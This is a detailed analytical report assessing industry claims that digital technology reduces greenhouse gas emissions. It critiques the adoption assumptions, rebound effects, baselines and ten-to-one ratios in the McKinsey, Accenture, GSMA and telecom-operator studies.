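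Car sharing, where members borrow a car from a common fleet, does better. *Does car sharing reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* (2019) compares people's travel emissions before and after they joined a scheme, including those from making vehicles and infrastructure. Membership cut an average member's annual travel emissions by 3 to 18%. A before-and-after comparison may overstate the saving, though. Somebody who moves to a city centre might sell her car, join a scheme and start walking to work in the same month, and the move would explain most of the change.

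Accenture's estimate for car sharing was much smaller, but it contains a mistake. Accenture assumed that 15% fewer cars would each travel 20% farther, and multiplied the two percentages to get a 3% saving. But 85% of the cars travelling 120% as far would increase the total distance by 2%. The error affects only about 5 Mt, and the same method did not always favour the industry. For route guidance, Accenture turned a 25% cut in distance and a 30% cut in fuel use into a combined saving of just 7.5%. Still, GeSI published both calculations in its appendix, and either mistake would have been easy to catch.

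Bieser and Kriukelyte also conclude in *Digitalization of passenger transport* that transport apps can raise or lower emissions. An app may replace a journey, prompt a new one, or lead a traveller to switch to a cleaner or dirtier vehicle.

### Online shopping and paper

McKinsey assumed that online shopping would cut emissions from shopping trips by only 3%, or 0.03 Gt. Accenture's forecast for 2030 was ten times as high, at 0.30 Gt. It assumed that 90% of potential users in OECD countries and 50% elsewhere would shop online, and that they would make half as many trips to the shops. Accenture put the resulting saving at 0.42 Gt, then subtracted 27.6% for delivery traffic.

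People did take up online shopping, which makes up 27.6% of British retail sales according to Wilson and colleagues, but the emissions saving is far less certain. Their main source, a review of 21 studies, gives results ranging from a 94% cut in emissions per purchase to a 140% increase.

An example with invented numbers can produce most of that range. A shopper drives 10 km to buy a pair of shoes and causes 1.5 kg of emissions. A van that delivers 100 parcels on one round causes 0.2 kg per parcel, so ordering online saves 87%. If she drives to the shop to try the shoes on and then orders them online, emissions are 1.7 kg, 13% more than if she had bought them there. If she then drives back to return them, the total is 3.2 kg, more than double. Most of the 21 studies left out such changes in behaviour, along with newer services such as very fast grocery delivery.

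Replacing paper with electronic documents was an older hope. The Climate Group conceded that the paperless office had not arrived, but McKinsey assumed that electronic documents would eliminate a quarter of the world's paper by 2020 and save 0.07 Gt. McKinsey did not explain why the next twelve years would be so different from the past.

McKinsey also assumed that CDs and DVDs would disappear, and it was nearly right about adoption, since streaming has replaced most of them. The saving was small, because 17 billion discs at 1 kg each come to only 0.02 Gt, before subtracting the effect of the energy that streaming uses. For digital substitutes of this kind, Wilson and colleagues report effects ranging from eliminating emissions to doubling them.

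### Lorry routes and factories

Route-planning software for lorries is a more promising case. McKinsey assumed that better routes would cut road transport by 14%. Studies in the Oxford transport review find that freight optimisation reduces the distance vehicles travel by 10 to 29%, so 14% looks reasonable. Adding better delivery networks, smoother driving and other measures brought McKinsey's total fuel saving to 27%, near the top of that range. Accenture assumed savings of up to 30% for road freight.

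These studies are also mostly simulations, which can leave out practical problems such as a closed loading bay. But hauliers pay for their own fuel, so they have a strong reason to use software that saves it. Accenture estimated that half of logistics companies in OECD countries had already adopted such tools by 2015, the highest initial adoption rate among the uses for which it gave one. That is good for the climate, but it also means that much of the saving would have happened without further encouragement.

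Accenture assumed that automation would cut emissions from industrial processes in factories by up to 50%, and that better control would cut emissions from motors by up to 40%. It based both figures on conversations with manufacturing experts. Wilson and colleagues observe that assumptions of up to 50% are common for industry but lack supporting evidence.

They looked instead at ten statistical studies of how industrial energy use changed as companies adopted more digital technology. A 1% increase in digitalisation was associated with anything from a 0.58% fall in energy use to a 0.04% rise. Most results showed a saving, but even the largest implies that a 10% increase in digitalisation would cut energy use by less than 6%. Two studies found that buying the equipment improved energy efficiency only if managers used it for that purpose.

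### Which products save energy most reliably

A few products save energy in nearly every study. All the results for smart lighting and appliance-level feedback show savings. Smart heating comes close, with a worst result of a 2% increase in energy use. So do systems that schedule electric car charging, which change the electricity system's emissions by between −14.5% and +0.6%, though mostly in simulations. Route planning consistently reduces the distance lorries travel.

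These products mostly do an existing job with less waste. A haulier with better routes, for example, sends out few if any extra lorries. Ride-hailing, online shopping and driverless cars, by contrast, make travel or buying easier, so people want more of it. For driverless cars, estimates range from a 45% cut in energy use to a 60% increase.

The way a digital application is meant to save energy is a poor predictor of whether it will, so a buyer also needs to know what the product will replace. In a statistical analysis of 23 applications, Wilson and colleagues found the largest savings, a median of 45%, where a digital service replaced something that used more energy. Applications that worked by "optimising" had a median increase of 2%. Yet optimising lorry routes usually saves energy, while ride-hailing wastes it when it replaces a bus trip.

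Savings also depend on the size of the activity. Replacing every disc saved less than a tenth of what McKinsey expected from cutting the electricity people use in buildings by a few percent.

### Willing users and borrowed adoption curves

Many of the gaps between forecast and measured savings come from two habits. One is the familiar mistake of applying volunteers' results to everybody. Suppose that one household in ten enjoys watching its smart meter and saves 15%, while the other nine save about 0.5%. A trial that recruits only enthusiasts will correctly measure a saving of 15%, but a random sample will show about 2%, as will national statistics if they are precise enough.

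The same problem affects telework, since the first people to ask for it may be those with the longest commutes. It affects carpooling even more, because a committed user needs a willing partner on the same route. It should matter much less for products that need no attention, such as lighting sensors.

The other habit is to borrow an adoption rate from a different technology. Accenture based many of its rates on Gartner's "hype cycle", a chart of how expectations of a new technology rise, collapse and recover as it becomes mainstream. Sometimes it used the hype cycle for a technology that was only loosely related. For ride sharing, it used the one for smart driving systems, although drivers who have such systems don't necessarily share rides. In GeSI's appendix, the entries for ride sharing and energy both describe the resulting figure as the adoption of "E-Health", apparently because somebody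 copied the text from the health entry.

Accenture started eight of its twelve uses, including telework, online shopping, smart buildings and remote healthcare, at exactly 5% adoption in OECD countries in 2015. These figures are very unlikely to be eight separate measurements. It projected that adoption of the eight would reach between 30% (smart buildings) and 90% (online shopping) by 2030.

The 5% figure for telework is rough, but it makes McKinsey's assumption of 30 to 40% by 2020 look too high. Seven of the twelve years had passed, and GeSI's own consultants thought almost all of the growth was still to come.

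An adoption curve that fits phones or software will usually rise too fast for these products. One person can decide to buy a phone and enjoy it the same day, while carpooling needs two people to agree every morning. A landlord may have to wait years for the next refit to install building controls, and the tenants then get the lower bills. GSMA's method avoids part of this problem by using forecasts of connected meters, which energy companies can install without waiting for customers to want them. However, the method still counts a meter as adopted if nobody looks at it.

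The table lists the main assumptions alongside the later evidence. Where it gives two adoption rates for 2030, the first is for OECD countries and the second is for the rest of the world.

| Product | Assumed effect for users | Assumed adoption | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart meters | 5% less energy (McKinsey); 3% (GSMA) | McKinsey: 75% of new homes, half of existing ones | About 2% in random samples |
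| Home controls | 12 to 16% less energy (McKinsey); up to 40% lower emissions (Accenture) | Accenture: 30% and 20% by 2030 | Median savings of 19 to 39%, from trials and simulations |
| Telework | 53% less commuting (Accenture) | 80% and 32% by 2030 | Distance driven changes by −20% to +4% |
| Carpooling | 30% less driving (Accenture) | 50% and 40% by 2030 | Platforms arranged 0.013% of French car journeys in 2022 |
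| Car sharing | 3% less driving (Accenture) | 50% and 40% by 2030 | Members' travel emissions fall by 3 to 18% |
| Ride-hailing | No separate estimate | No separate estimate | Distance driven rises by 82 to 90% |
| Online shopping | Half as many shopping trips (Accenture) | 90% and 50% by 2030 | Emissions per purchase change by −94% to +140% |
| Lorry routes and loads | 14% less road transport from itineraries (McKinsey); up to 30% (Accenture) | Accenture: 85% and 75% by 2030 | 10 to 29% less distance, mostly in simulations |

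## Rebound effects and emissions that digital technology adds

A trial of a thermostat or a route planner usually ends with the product. The researchers learn how much gas or diesel the users saved, but not what the users did with the money, or how much a haulier's business grew once its costs fell. Economists count such responses as rebound and express them as a share of the expected saving:

*Rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)*

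Suppose a woman starts working from home, and an analyst expects this to save 100 kg of CO2e a month. Heating her home during the day adds 25 kg, and extra trips to the shops add 15 kg. The actual saving is 60 kg, so the rebound is 40% of the expected saving. If she also spends her free time on weekend drives that add another 80 kg, her emissions end up 20 kg higher than before, and the rebound is 120%. Economists call a rebound above 100% "backfire".

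The economist William Stanley Jevons described a rebound effect in 1865, when he argued that more efficient use of coal had increased England's coal consumption, although engineers had hoped it would make the coal last longer. *Rebound Effects and ICT* (Gossart, 2015) reviewed the evidence for digital technology and found that few researchers had measured the effect.

Rebound is difficult to measure because the expected saving depends on how much demand would have grown without the efficiency improvement. According to Freitag and colleagues, data centres' electricity use rose only from 194 to 205 TWh during the 2010s, while the amount of computing they did rose by 550%. Each unit of computing therefore needed 84% less electricity. If demand would have stayed at its 2010 level without that improvement, the expected saving was 163 TWh a year. Electricity use rose by 11 TWh instead, a rebound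 of 107%. If demand would have grown just as much anyway, the improvement saved more than 1,000 TWh a year and there was no rebound. The true rebound is probably somewhere in between, since cheaper computing encouraged some of the growth. Freitag and colleagues accept that nobody has proved backfire (a rebound above 100%) in the digital industry, but they think it risky to assume it does not happen.

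### Direct rebound: using more of the same service

When a service becomes cheaper, people tend to use more of it, an effect called direct rebound. If a car needs 10% less fuel per kilometre and its owner drives 2% farther, fuel use falls by 8.2% instead of 10%, a rebound of 18%. Researchers estimate direct rebound from records of prices and use, and they have to allow for income because people drive more when they earn more.

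Gossart cites estimates of the rebound effect for energy efficiency in general of 0 to 50% for consumers, 24% for American manufacturing and about 15% for British industry. He suggests that a government agency planning an insulation programme might deduct 30% from the savings it expects.

Gossart also treats French fuel use as evidence of rebound, but this evidence is weaker. Between 1990 and 2012, the fuel a medium-sized French car used per kilometre fell by about a fifth, yet fuel use on French roads rose from 32 to 36 million tonnes of oil equivalent. However, the average distance per car stayed at about 13,000 km a year, and fuel use rose mainly because the number of cars grew from 24 to 32 million. Cheaper driving may have contributed to that growth, but so may higher incomes and a larger population.

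The same difficulty arises with mobile phones. In Switzerland, the average phone's mass fell by a factor of 4.4 between 1990 and 2005, while the total mass of all phones grew eightfold, which implies about 35 times as many phones. People bought them because they had become cheaper and more useful as well as smaller, and nobody can say how many they would have bought if only the weight had changed. Digital products usually improve in several ways at once, so an estimate based on energy costs alone is likely to miss much of the extra use.

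Leaving rebound out matters more for some products than for others. Wilson and colleagues judge that it makes little difference for freight planning or the timing of electric car charging, where the software changes the cost of the activity only slightly. They expect it to make a large difference for online shopping, which makes buying quicker and more impulsive. They also looked at websites where people rent, share or resell goods. Estimates of the effect on emissions run from an 89% cut, if each used item replaces a new one, to a 55% increase, if people use the savings to buy more or rarely give up a new purchase.

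Freight also shows some rebound. Gossart cites a study of electronic management systems that were meant to fill heavy lorries better. The study found that the lorries ran about 8% less full on their outward journeys.

### Indirect rebound: spending the money and time elsewhere

A household that saves money on one thing can spend it on another. Researchers estimate this indirect rebound by combining household budgets with input-output tables, which give the energy use or emissions per euro of spending.

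The household whose thermostat saves 1,000 kWh of gas and 200 kg of CO2e a year might save €80 on its bill. If it spends the money on ordinary goods that cause 0.25 kg per euro, it adds 20 kg, a rebound of 10%. If it puts the money towards a cheap flight that causes 1.5 kg per euro, it adds 120 kg, a rebound of 60%. (The prices and emission rates are invented.) The method assumes that other prices stay the same, which is reasonable for one household but not for a whole country.

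People also find new uses for the time they save. Gossart reports case studies in four countries that compared the weekly commuting teleworkers avoided with the extra distance they and their families drove.

| Country | Commuting avoided (km a week) | Extra driving (km a week) | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 105 | 77 | 73% |
| Netherlands | 98 | 42 | 43% |
| Germany | 283 | 53 | 19% |
| Italy | 242 | 33 | 14% |

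The percentages differ mainly because the commutes differ. The Germans drove more extra kilometres than the Dutch, but they had avoided nearly three times as much commuting. The rebound for all four cases combined is 28%. A telework programme would therefore save most if it concentrated on people who live far from work, provided they do not then move even farther away. These figures exclude heating at home and whatever people bought with the money they saved on fuel.

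Other cases had mixed results. A comparison of university courses found that teaching online saved no energy or carbon dioxide compared with printed distance-learning materials, because students used computers and heated their homes. A later study of 30 courses at 15 British institutions found that online teaching did reduce the use of materials and travel despite rebound. A Dutch case study of an online computer retailer found clear backfire, because the effects of higher spending power and freed travel time greatly exceeded the direct energy savings.

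### Economy-wide rebound: cheaper energy and faster growth

If millions of drivers need less petrol, its price falls and other people buy more of it. If factories need less energy to make steel, steel becomes cheaper, builders use more of it and the economy grows. No trial can detect these effects, because the people who respond to the lower prices may never have used the product.

Economists usually estimate economy-wide rebound effects with a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations that describes how producers and consumers respond to prices. They run the model once without an efficiency improvement and once with it, for example with every industry needing 5% less energy for the same work. They then compare the fall in energy use between the two runs with the 5% that a simple calculation predicts. If energy use falls by only 2%, the rebound is 60%.

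*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviews 21 studies of this kind. Their mean rebound was 58%, but the results ranged from about 12% to more than 200% when the modellers varied their assumptions. Another 12 studies, which used statistical analysis of past data and other kinds of model, had a mean of 71%. Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings from energy efficiency.

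Rebound estimates are sensitive to details that have little to do with the technology. One study found a rebound of about 30% when British industries became 5% more efficient, while another found a rebound above 130% when Scottish industries made the same improvement. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so cheaper production leads to more exports. One statistical study produced national estimates from −2,716% for Brazil to +636% for Indonesia, which Brockway and colleagues consider implausible.

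They give particular weight to two studies. A global model of actual efficiency policies found a rebound of about 50% by 2030, and a statistical study of the United States found about 100% after four years. Efficiency would save half of what engineers expect under the first estimate and almost nothing under the second.

The average may be too high for some digital products. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, distinguish efficiency gains that cost nothing from gains that result from a particular policy. Most of the models that Brockway and colleagues reviewed assume efficiency gains are free. A household that pays €200 for a thermostat has less left to spend, so its rebound should be smaller.

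For other digital products, the average may be too low. The models assume that only energy efficiency improves. But a factory that installs automation also saves labour and materials, so it may expand its output much more. The economist Steve Sorrell, whose earlier work Gossart discusses, expects large rebounds from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, which change many industries at once, and smaller ones from equipment designed only to save energy. By that reasoning, installing lighting sensors is a safer way to cut emissions than a general programme to computerise industry. Gossart found no study that measured economy-wide rebound for digital technology.

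Rebound in energy use can also differ from rebound in emissions. In one Scandinavian model, making homes more efficient cut energy use, with a rebound of about 40%, but raised carbon emissions. The electricity households saved was already clean, and producing what they bought instead caused more emissions.

The table applies different rebounds to the savings forecast in *SMART 2020*, as if all 7.8 Gt had otherwise appeared.

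| Rebound | Where the figure comes from | Savings left (Gt) | Ratio to the forecast footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | McKinsey's assumption for nearly every item | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| 11% | Accenture's own estimate for 2030 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| 30% | Gossart's suggested deduction for insulation | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| 58% | Mean of 21 equilibrium models | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 71% | Mean of 12 other studies | 2.3 | 1.6 |
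| 82% | Break-even | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The 11% comes from an appendix to *#SMARTer2030*, in which Accenture estimated a rebound of 1.37 Gt. Freitag and colleagues point out that Accenture did not subtract this from the 12.1 Gt of savings. Subtracting it would have lowered the ratio for 2030 from 9.7 to 8.6. Freitag and colleagues think even 1.37 Gt is almost certainly far too low.

A rebound of ordinary size would therefore not have wiped out the benefit that GeSI forecast if the rest of the forecast was right, but it could have done so in combination with other errors. If people had adopted the technologies half as widely as McKinsey assumed and the rebound had been 58%, the ratio would have fallen to 1.1.

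### Why statistical studies of digitalisation disagree

Some researchers look for a link between digitalisation and energy use across whole countries or industries instead of studying individual products. In principle this captures every kind of rebound at once, but the results conflict. Horner and colleagues (2016), in *Known unknowns*, note considerable disagreement even about whether digital technology raises or lowers energy use overall. *Is digitalisation boosting the decarbonisation of industries* lists two studies that found net savings (2016 and 2022) and two that found increases (2017 and 2020).

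Much of the conflict comes from how researchers treat economic growth. Suppose the spread of internet use in a country leads its companies to use 3% less energy per dollar of output and produce 5% more. Their total energy use rises by about 1.9%. A researcher who compares countries or years with the same output will report a 3% fall, and one who lets output vary will report a 1.9% rise. Both are correct, but only the second figure includes the rebound that comes through growth.

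Most of the ten industrial studies that Wilson and colleagues reviewed adjust for output or for closely related measures, such as the number of employees. Most of them found savings, but the industry's total energy use may not have fallen.

Results also depend on how researchers measure digitalisation. They have used spending on computers, the number of robots and even patents. A country with many robots may have few home internet connections, so two studies of the same countries can measure different things. Wilson and colleagues also report that the effect on energy use seems to vary with a country's level of development, so the choice of countries can change the result.

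A correlation may also have a cause other than digital technology. Rich countries tend to have good internet connections, and some have moved factories abroad. Brockway and colleagues cite these moves as part of the reason energy use has at times fallen in Britain and Denmark while their economies grew. In a regression, the fall could look like an effect of the internet, even though foreign factories now use the energy to make the same goods.

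Comparing companies within one country avoids some of these problems. *Electricity Consumption Increases with Advancing Digital Transformation*, from the German economic research institute ZEW, describes such a study, and its main result is in the title. That result is hard to reconcile with a forecast that digital tools will cut electricity use wherever companies install them. Higher electricity use does not necessarily mean higher emissions, however, since a factory might replace a gas furnace with an electric one.

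Lange, Pohl and Santarius (2020), in *Digitalization and energy consumption*, tried to explain digitalisation's overall effect on energy use with an analytical model. In their account, digitalisation lowers energy use by making processes more efficient and shifting the economy towards services. Making and running digital equipment raises energy use, as does the economic growth that comes from higher productivity. They conclude that the increases outweigh the savings, partly because digital services use a lot of energy and often add to older forms of production without replacing them.

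Their case is plausible, but it depends heavily on how much economic growth they attribute to digital technology. If other inventions would have produced the same growth, the energy it needed should not be counted against digital technology. Anyone who attributes the growth to digital technology should also count the benefits, such as higher incomes, when deciding whether the extra energy was worth using.

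### Added emissions: oil, advertising and fast delivery

Digital technology can also raise emissions when nobody has tried to save energy, most clearly when software helps an oil company pump more oil. The rebound formula leaves out these emissions because it measures only how much of an expected saving is lost.

Roussilhe, Dromard and Mitra (2026), in *Counting own goals*, used input-output tables for 2000 to 2022 to trace the digital sector's sales to the oil and gas industry. On average, these made up about 2% of the sector's sales. They grew from about $20 billion in 2000 to $48 billion in 2022. That year, the sector sold more than four times as much to oil and gas companies as to renewable and nuclear energy.

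The four-to-one comparison is rough because the tables combine digital companies with printing and postal services, and count gas-fired power stations as part of the oil and gas industry. The oil and gas industry is also very large, so it would buy more of most things. Roussilhe and colleagues state that the figures do not show that digital purchases caused companies to produce more oil or gas.

To estimate what the emissions could be, they took a contract that Microsoft announced in 2019 with XTO Energy, a subsidiary of ExxonMobil. Microsoft supplied sensors, cloud computing and software for shale oil wells in the Permian Basin, in the south-western United States. It said that the system could raise output by 50,000 barrels a day by 2025, about 5% of what XTO planned to produce there. Roussilhe and colleagues assumed that wells would be idle 15% of the time and that each barrel causes about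 432 kg of carbon dioxide:

*50,000 barrels × 365 days × 0.85 × 432 kg = 6.7 Mt a year*

That equals 43% of Microsoft's reported 2024 emissions by the market-based method, or 27% by the location-based method. Companies generally leave such projects out of their own totals.

The 6.7 Mt estimate shares a weakness with many claims of avoided emissions, since it relies on a supplier's sales forecast. Nobody has measured the extra barrels. The estimate also assumes that they all add to world oil consumption, but some would probably displace oil from other producers. If half did, the added emissions would be half as large. On the other hand, Roussilhe and colleagues used the figure for conventional oil, which takes less energy to extract than shale oil.

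Their second example, of software for refineries, is much less convincing. They divided the emissions of Valero, a large American refiner, by its profits, and multiplied the result by the money that refineries could save with the software. This gives up to 3.5 Mt a year for one plant. But a refinery that saves money by analysing crude oil faster does not necessarily process more oil, and its emissions may not change.

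Forecasts of what AI could do for oil companies are even larger. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that AI-supported analysis could help extract another 470 to 1,000 billion barrels from existing fields by 2050. Roussilhe and colleagues calculate that this would add 7.8 to 16.6 Gt of emissions a year, and call the figures unrealistic or even absurd. After 20 years of trying, the oil industry has brought only a few digital technologies to maturity, such as wellhead sensors and cloud computing. The technology sector's promises to oil companies deserve as much scepticism as its forecasts of savings.

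The emissions added by advertising and delivery are more familiar but even harder to total. If an online advertisement persuades someone to buy a jacket, making and shipping the jacket causes emissions. An advertiser can measure the extra sales by showing the advertisement to a random half of its audience, but cannot tell from this what the buyers would otherwise have done with the money. Freitag and colleagues give the similar example of online booking, which has made flights far easier to buy and has contributed to the growth of aviation.

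The main problem with delivery is speed. The van in the shoe-shopping example carried 100 parcels and emitted 0.2 kg per parcel. If the shop promises delivery within two hours and the van has to drive just as far with only 25 parcels, emissions rise to 0.8 kg per parcel. The shop can measure this increase from its fuel and parcel records, so it is one of the easier added effects to check.

### Whether savings last without a carbon price or cap

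The Climate Group warned in 2008 that greater efficiency might not lower emissions without a cap. Freitag and colleagues go further, arguing that savings from digital technology will not reduce total emissions unless governments limit them. They observe that world emissions kept rising through decades of digital efficiency gains. They expect companies to grow as they become more efficient, including in high-emission industries. Air travel, for example, grew alongside video traffic until the pandemic.

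Other researchers think much of the saving remains. CREDS, a British research centre on energy demand, contrasts two positions. Skip Laitner and Karen Ehrhardt-Martinez claimed in 2008 that digital technology could save up to ten times the energy it uses. Ray Galvin warned in 2015 that growth in the number and power of devices could more than cancel the savings. In *The ICT/electronics question* (2015), Galvin notes that electronics' share of the world's electricity use rose from 4% in 2007 to 4.7% in 2012, although the equipment had become about 30% more efficient each year for five decades.

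The disagreement is partly about how to define rebound. Freitag and colleagues count any increase in emissions that digital technology causes, including increases from easier flight booking. Brockway and colleagues count only responses to better energy efficiency. Someone could accept the average rebound of 58% that Brockway and colleagues report and still agree with Freitag and colleagues that digital technology as a whole raises emissions.

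The evidence so far doesn't settle the matter for either side. World emissions are as poor a test here as they were for the 2020 forecasts, and the average of 58% comes from models of other technologies, so it doesn't prove that the savings lasted. Still, a partial rebound is the better assumption for products that do little except save energy, while backfire is a more serious possibility for products that make travel, shopping or production much easier.

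A government can allow for rebound by setting stricter efficiency targets. If rebound cancels half of every saving, the government needs twice the improvement to reach the same result. Brockway and Sorrell (2021) also list carbon taxes as a possible response. If a smart heating system cuts the gas needed for a warm home by 10% and a tax raises the price of gas by 11%, warmth costs the household about as much as before (0.9 × 1.11 = 1.0), and it has no new reason to heat the spare room. A tax on other fuels would also discourage the household from using any money it saves to take a flight. A tax works less well if people hardly respond to prices, and it does not guarantee any particular level of emissions.

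An emissions cap limits total emissions if the government enforces it. Suppose a country allows 100 Mt of emissions a year and companies must hold a permit for each tonne. A new digital product cuts emissions from buildings by 5 Mt. This frees permits for 5 Mt, the permit price falls, and a cement maker buys them. Total emissions are still 100 Mt, so the rebound is 100%, but the country has met its limit more cheaply. The government could then lower the cap to 95 Mt, a real cut that the product helped make possible.

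Under a cap, companies could therefore no longer say that their products reduced total emissions, only that they made the cap easier to meet. A new data centre or a more productive oil well also could not push emissions above the cap, though it would leave fewer permits for everyone else. Freitag and colleagues think digital technology would be so useful under a global cap that its share of world emissions could justifiably rise.

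A cap that covers only some emissions gives weaker protection against rebound effects. If it covers power stations but not aviation, a family that saves electricity frees permits for another electricity user. If the family then spends the money it saved on a flight, total emissions rise. Emissions could also rise if factories moved from a country with a cap to one without, which is why Freitag and colleagues call for a global limit.

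## Baselines, credit and the ten-to-one ratio

A saving that remains after rebound can still produce very different ratios, depending on what analysts compare it with and who gets the credit. The best-known ratio comes from *The Enablement Effect*, which the Carbon Trust prepared in 2019 for the GSMA, the mobile operators' association. The GSMA claimed that mobile technology had avoided 2,135 Mt of emissions in 2018, about ten times the industry's own footprint of 220 Mt. Networks accounted for 132 Mt of that footprint, and making and charging phones for 88 Mt.

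### How the Carbon Trust arrived at 2,135 Mt

The Carbon Trust listed 33 uses of mobile technology, from crop sensors to home-sharing apps. For each use, it estimated a saving per unit and multiplied that by the number of units, usually connected devices or smartphone owners. It calculated the savings per unit in 14 countries, used those countries to represent five world regions, and added up the regional totals.

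The estimate for ships shows how this works and how it can go wrong. The Carbon Trust started from the world fleet's emissions, 972 Mt a year from 54,897 vessels, or about 17,700 tonnes per ship. It assumed that better routing saves 2% of this, or 354 tonnes, a cautious figure, since its source suggested up to 5%. A 2% saving on every ship comes to only 19 Mt, but GSMA's total for shipping is 110 Mt. That total implies about 312,000 connected ships, nearly six times the size of the fleet. The Carbon Trust probably multiplied the saving per ship by the number of mobile connections, although one ship can have several.

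The largest item, 240 Mt from inventory management, also looks too high. The Carbon Trust assumed that connected stock control cuts a warehouse's energy use by 15%, and put the total saving at 398 TWh a year. Both figures can be right only if the warehouses concerned would otherwise use about 2,650 TWh of electricity and gas a year, which is more than a tenth of the electricity McKinsey expected the world to generate in 2020.

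About half of the 2,135 Mt is based on a survey. In October 2019, a market research firm questioned 6,115 smartphone owners online in Britain, the United States, Mexico, Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Their answers were used to estimate the savings from twelve uses, such as video calls, mobile shopping and public transport apps, which total 1,052 Mt.

For these twelve uses, British respondents represent all of Europe, and 1,000 South Africans represent all of the Middle East and Africa. The South African answers led to an estimated saving of 200 Mt for that region, nearly as much as the mobile industry's worldwide footprint. This includes 49 Mt from people who joined conference calls by phone instead of travelling to meetings, more than the figure for Europe and North America combined. It is doubtful that South Africans who answer online surveys are representative of smartphone owners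 in Egypt or Ethiopia. The Carbon Trust was surprised by how many respondents said they regularly worked from home.

Accommodation sharing, through services such as Airbnb, accounts for 221.5 Mt, as much as the industry's whole footprint. Survey respondents reported how often they booked such stays, and the Carbon Trust assumed that each night replaced one in a hotel. An Airbnb report had suggested that staying in a home instead of a hotel cuts emissions by 61% in the United States and 89% in Europe. The Carbon Trust had no data for other regions, so it assumed a 50% cut there. Those regions account for 85% of the 221.5 Mt.

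The assumption about hotels matters as much as the percentages. Suppose a hotel night causes 20 kg of emissions and a night in a flat causes 10 kg. If ten guests would otherwise have spent the night in hotels, sharing saves 100 kg. But if five of them would have stayed at home without the cheap flat, their nights add 50 kg, which cancels the 50 kg that the other five save, and their journeys add further emissions.

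In other places the Carbon Trust was more careful than GeSI's consultants had been. It assumed that smart grids cut electricity losses by 7.5%, after considering the 30% in *SMART 2020*. It also found that ride-hailing had increased emissions by 31 Mt and subtracted this from the total, although the main text of GSMA's report describes ride-hailing as a way to reduce emissions. For home working, it deducted the extra energy people use at home. In China this outweighed the saving from commuting, because few respondents drove to work and the electricity came mostly from high-emission sources.

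GSMA presented the ten-to-one ratio as a doubling in four years. *Mobile Carbon Impact*, a 2015 report by GeSI and the Carbon Trust, had found a ratio of five to one. That report covered only Europe and North America, which provide 37% of the savings in the 2019 count, so the two ratios do not show that savings doubled in the places both reports covered. GSMA nevertheless suggested that savings could double again by 2025.

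### From ten to one to two to one

Roussilhe (2021), in *Analyse des affirmations d'impacts positifs de la numérisation sur le climat* ("Analysis of claims that digitalisation benefits the climate"), objected to the ratio's denominator. Many of the savings depend on more than phones and mobile networks. A home-sharing service runs on servers in data centres, for example, and a business video call may reach colleagues on laptops with fixed broadband. Roussilhe therefore divided the 2,135 Mt by the footprint of the entire digital sector, about 1,100 Mt, and got a ratio of two to one.

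This correction may go too far. The 1,100 Mt footprint includes televisions, which have little to do with most of these services. Dividing the savings by the 764 Mt that Malmodin's team estimated for the sector without televisions gives a ratio of 2.8. Fixed networks also enable savings that the Carbon Trust did not count, so the whole sector's footprint is too large a divisor for mobile savings alone. But Roussilhe is right that the savings and the footprint should cover the same equipment.

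The table shows how both versions of the ratio change when some of the weaker savings are left out.

| Savings included | Savings (Mt) | Ratio to the mobile footprint (220 Mt) | Ratio to the whole sector's footprint (1,100 Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, as published | 2,136 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| Without accommodation sharing | 1,914 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| Without the twelve uses from the survey | 1,084 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
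| The same, with shipping limited to 2% of the fleet's emissions | 993 | 4.5 | 0.9 |

Leaving out everything from the survey is too severe, since video calls clearly replace some journeys. But the table shows a two-to-one benefit against the whole sector's footprint when the survey answers are included, and none when they are left out.

The summary on GSMA's website does not mention this uncertainty. *The Enablement Effect 2019* (GSMA, 2019) states that the use of mobile technology "powered a global reduction" of around 2,135 Mt, as if this were a measured figure.

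### Ratios from individual operators

Many telecoms companies publish ratios of their own. *The greenhouse gas (GHG) reduction potential of ICT* (Bieser, Coroamă and colleagues, 2024) compared the claims of eight large operators. For 2020, Swisscom reported a ratio of 2.9, BT 3.1, AT&T 5.4, Deutsche Telekom 7.1 and the Japanese company NTT 10.5, although they offer similar services.

Vodafone's ratio rose from 4.4 in 2021 to 25.7 in 2023. The company attributed this mainly to smart logistics and fleet management. It had also included 28 services in its calculation, up from a previous maximum of 13. Bieser and colleagues point out that adding a service to the calculation can look like progress even if customers have used that service for years.

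Operators also define their footprints differently. Some divide by all their emissions, including those of suppliers, and others only by emissions from their own fuel and purchased energy. If an operator's customers save 10 Mt, its own energy use causes 1 Mt and its supply chain causes another 3 Mt, the ratio is 10 by the narrow method and 2.5 by the full one.

The operators do not publish their detailed calculations, so Bieser and colleagues could not correct the ratios or estimate their margins of error. They think the claims are probably too optimistic, and the accounting choices behind the claims may explain why.

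### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a company's staff took 1,000 flights in 2015, the year it bought a video-conferencing system, and 700 flights in 2025. Compared with 2015, the system seems to have saved 300 flights. But the company also grew by half, so an analyst could project 1,500 flights without the system and claim a saving of 800. If the company had also cut its travel budget, so that staff would have taken only 900 flights without the system, the true saving is 200.

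A projected baseline can therefore make the saving larger or smaller than a fixed one would. Its advantage is that analysts have to state what they expect to change, so others can dispute those expectations. Coroamă and colleagues recommend projected baselines but also cite the warning that anyone can enlarge a saving by choosing a pessimistic one.

Most of the eight operators did not explain their baseline. BT used 2012, and AT&T's method can be read as using either 2015 or the year three years before each service began. Bieser and colleagues object that many of the services were already available by those dates. For example, people who could work from home before 2012 may have chosen to live farther from the office because of it. Assuming that they would have had the same long commute without telework would then overstate the travel that telework avoids.

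The same problem affects the 149 Mt that GSMA credited to video calls with friends and family. The survey asked people with relatives more than two hours away how much more often they would visit if smartphones did not exist. The Carbon Trust then assumed that each visit meant travelling 200 km by land or 1,800 km by air. But people without smartphones could still use a computer or an ordinary telephone, and few can say with confidence how much more often they would visit. Roussilhe wrote in *Que peut le numérique pour la transition écologique ?* that such a calculation shows that emissions were avoided in theory, but not that they would otherwise have occurred.

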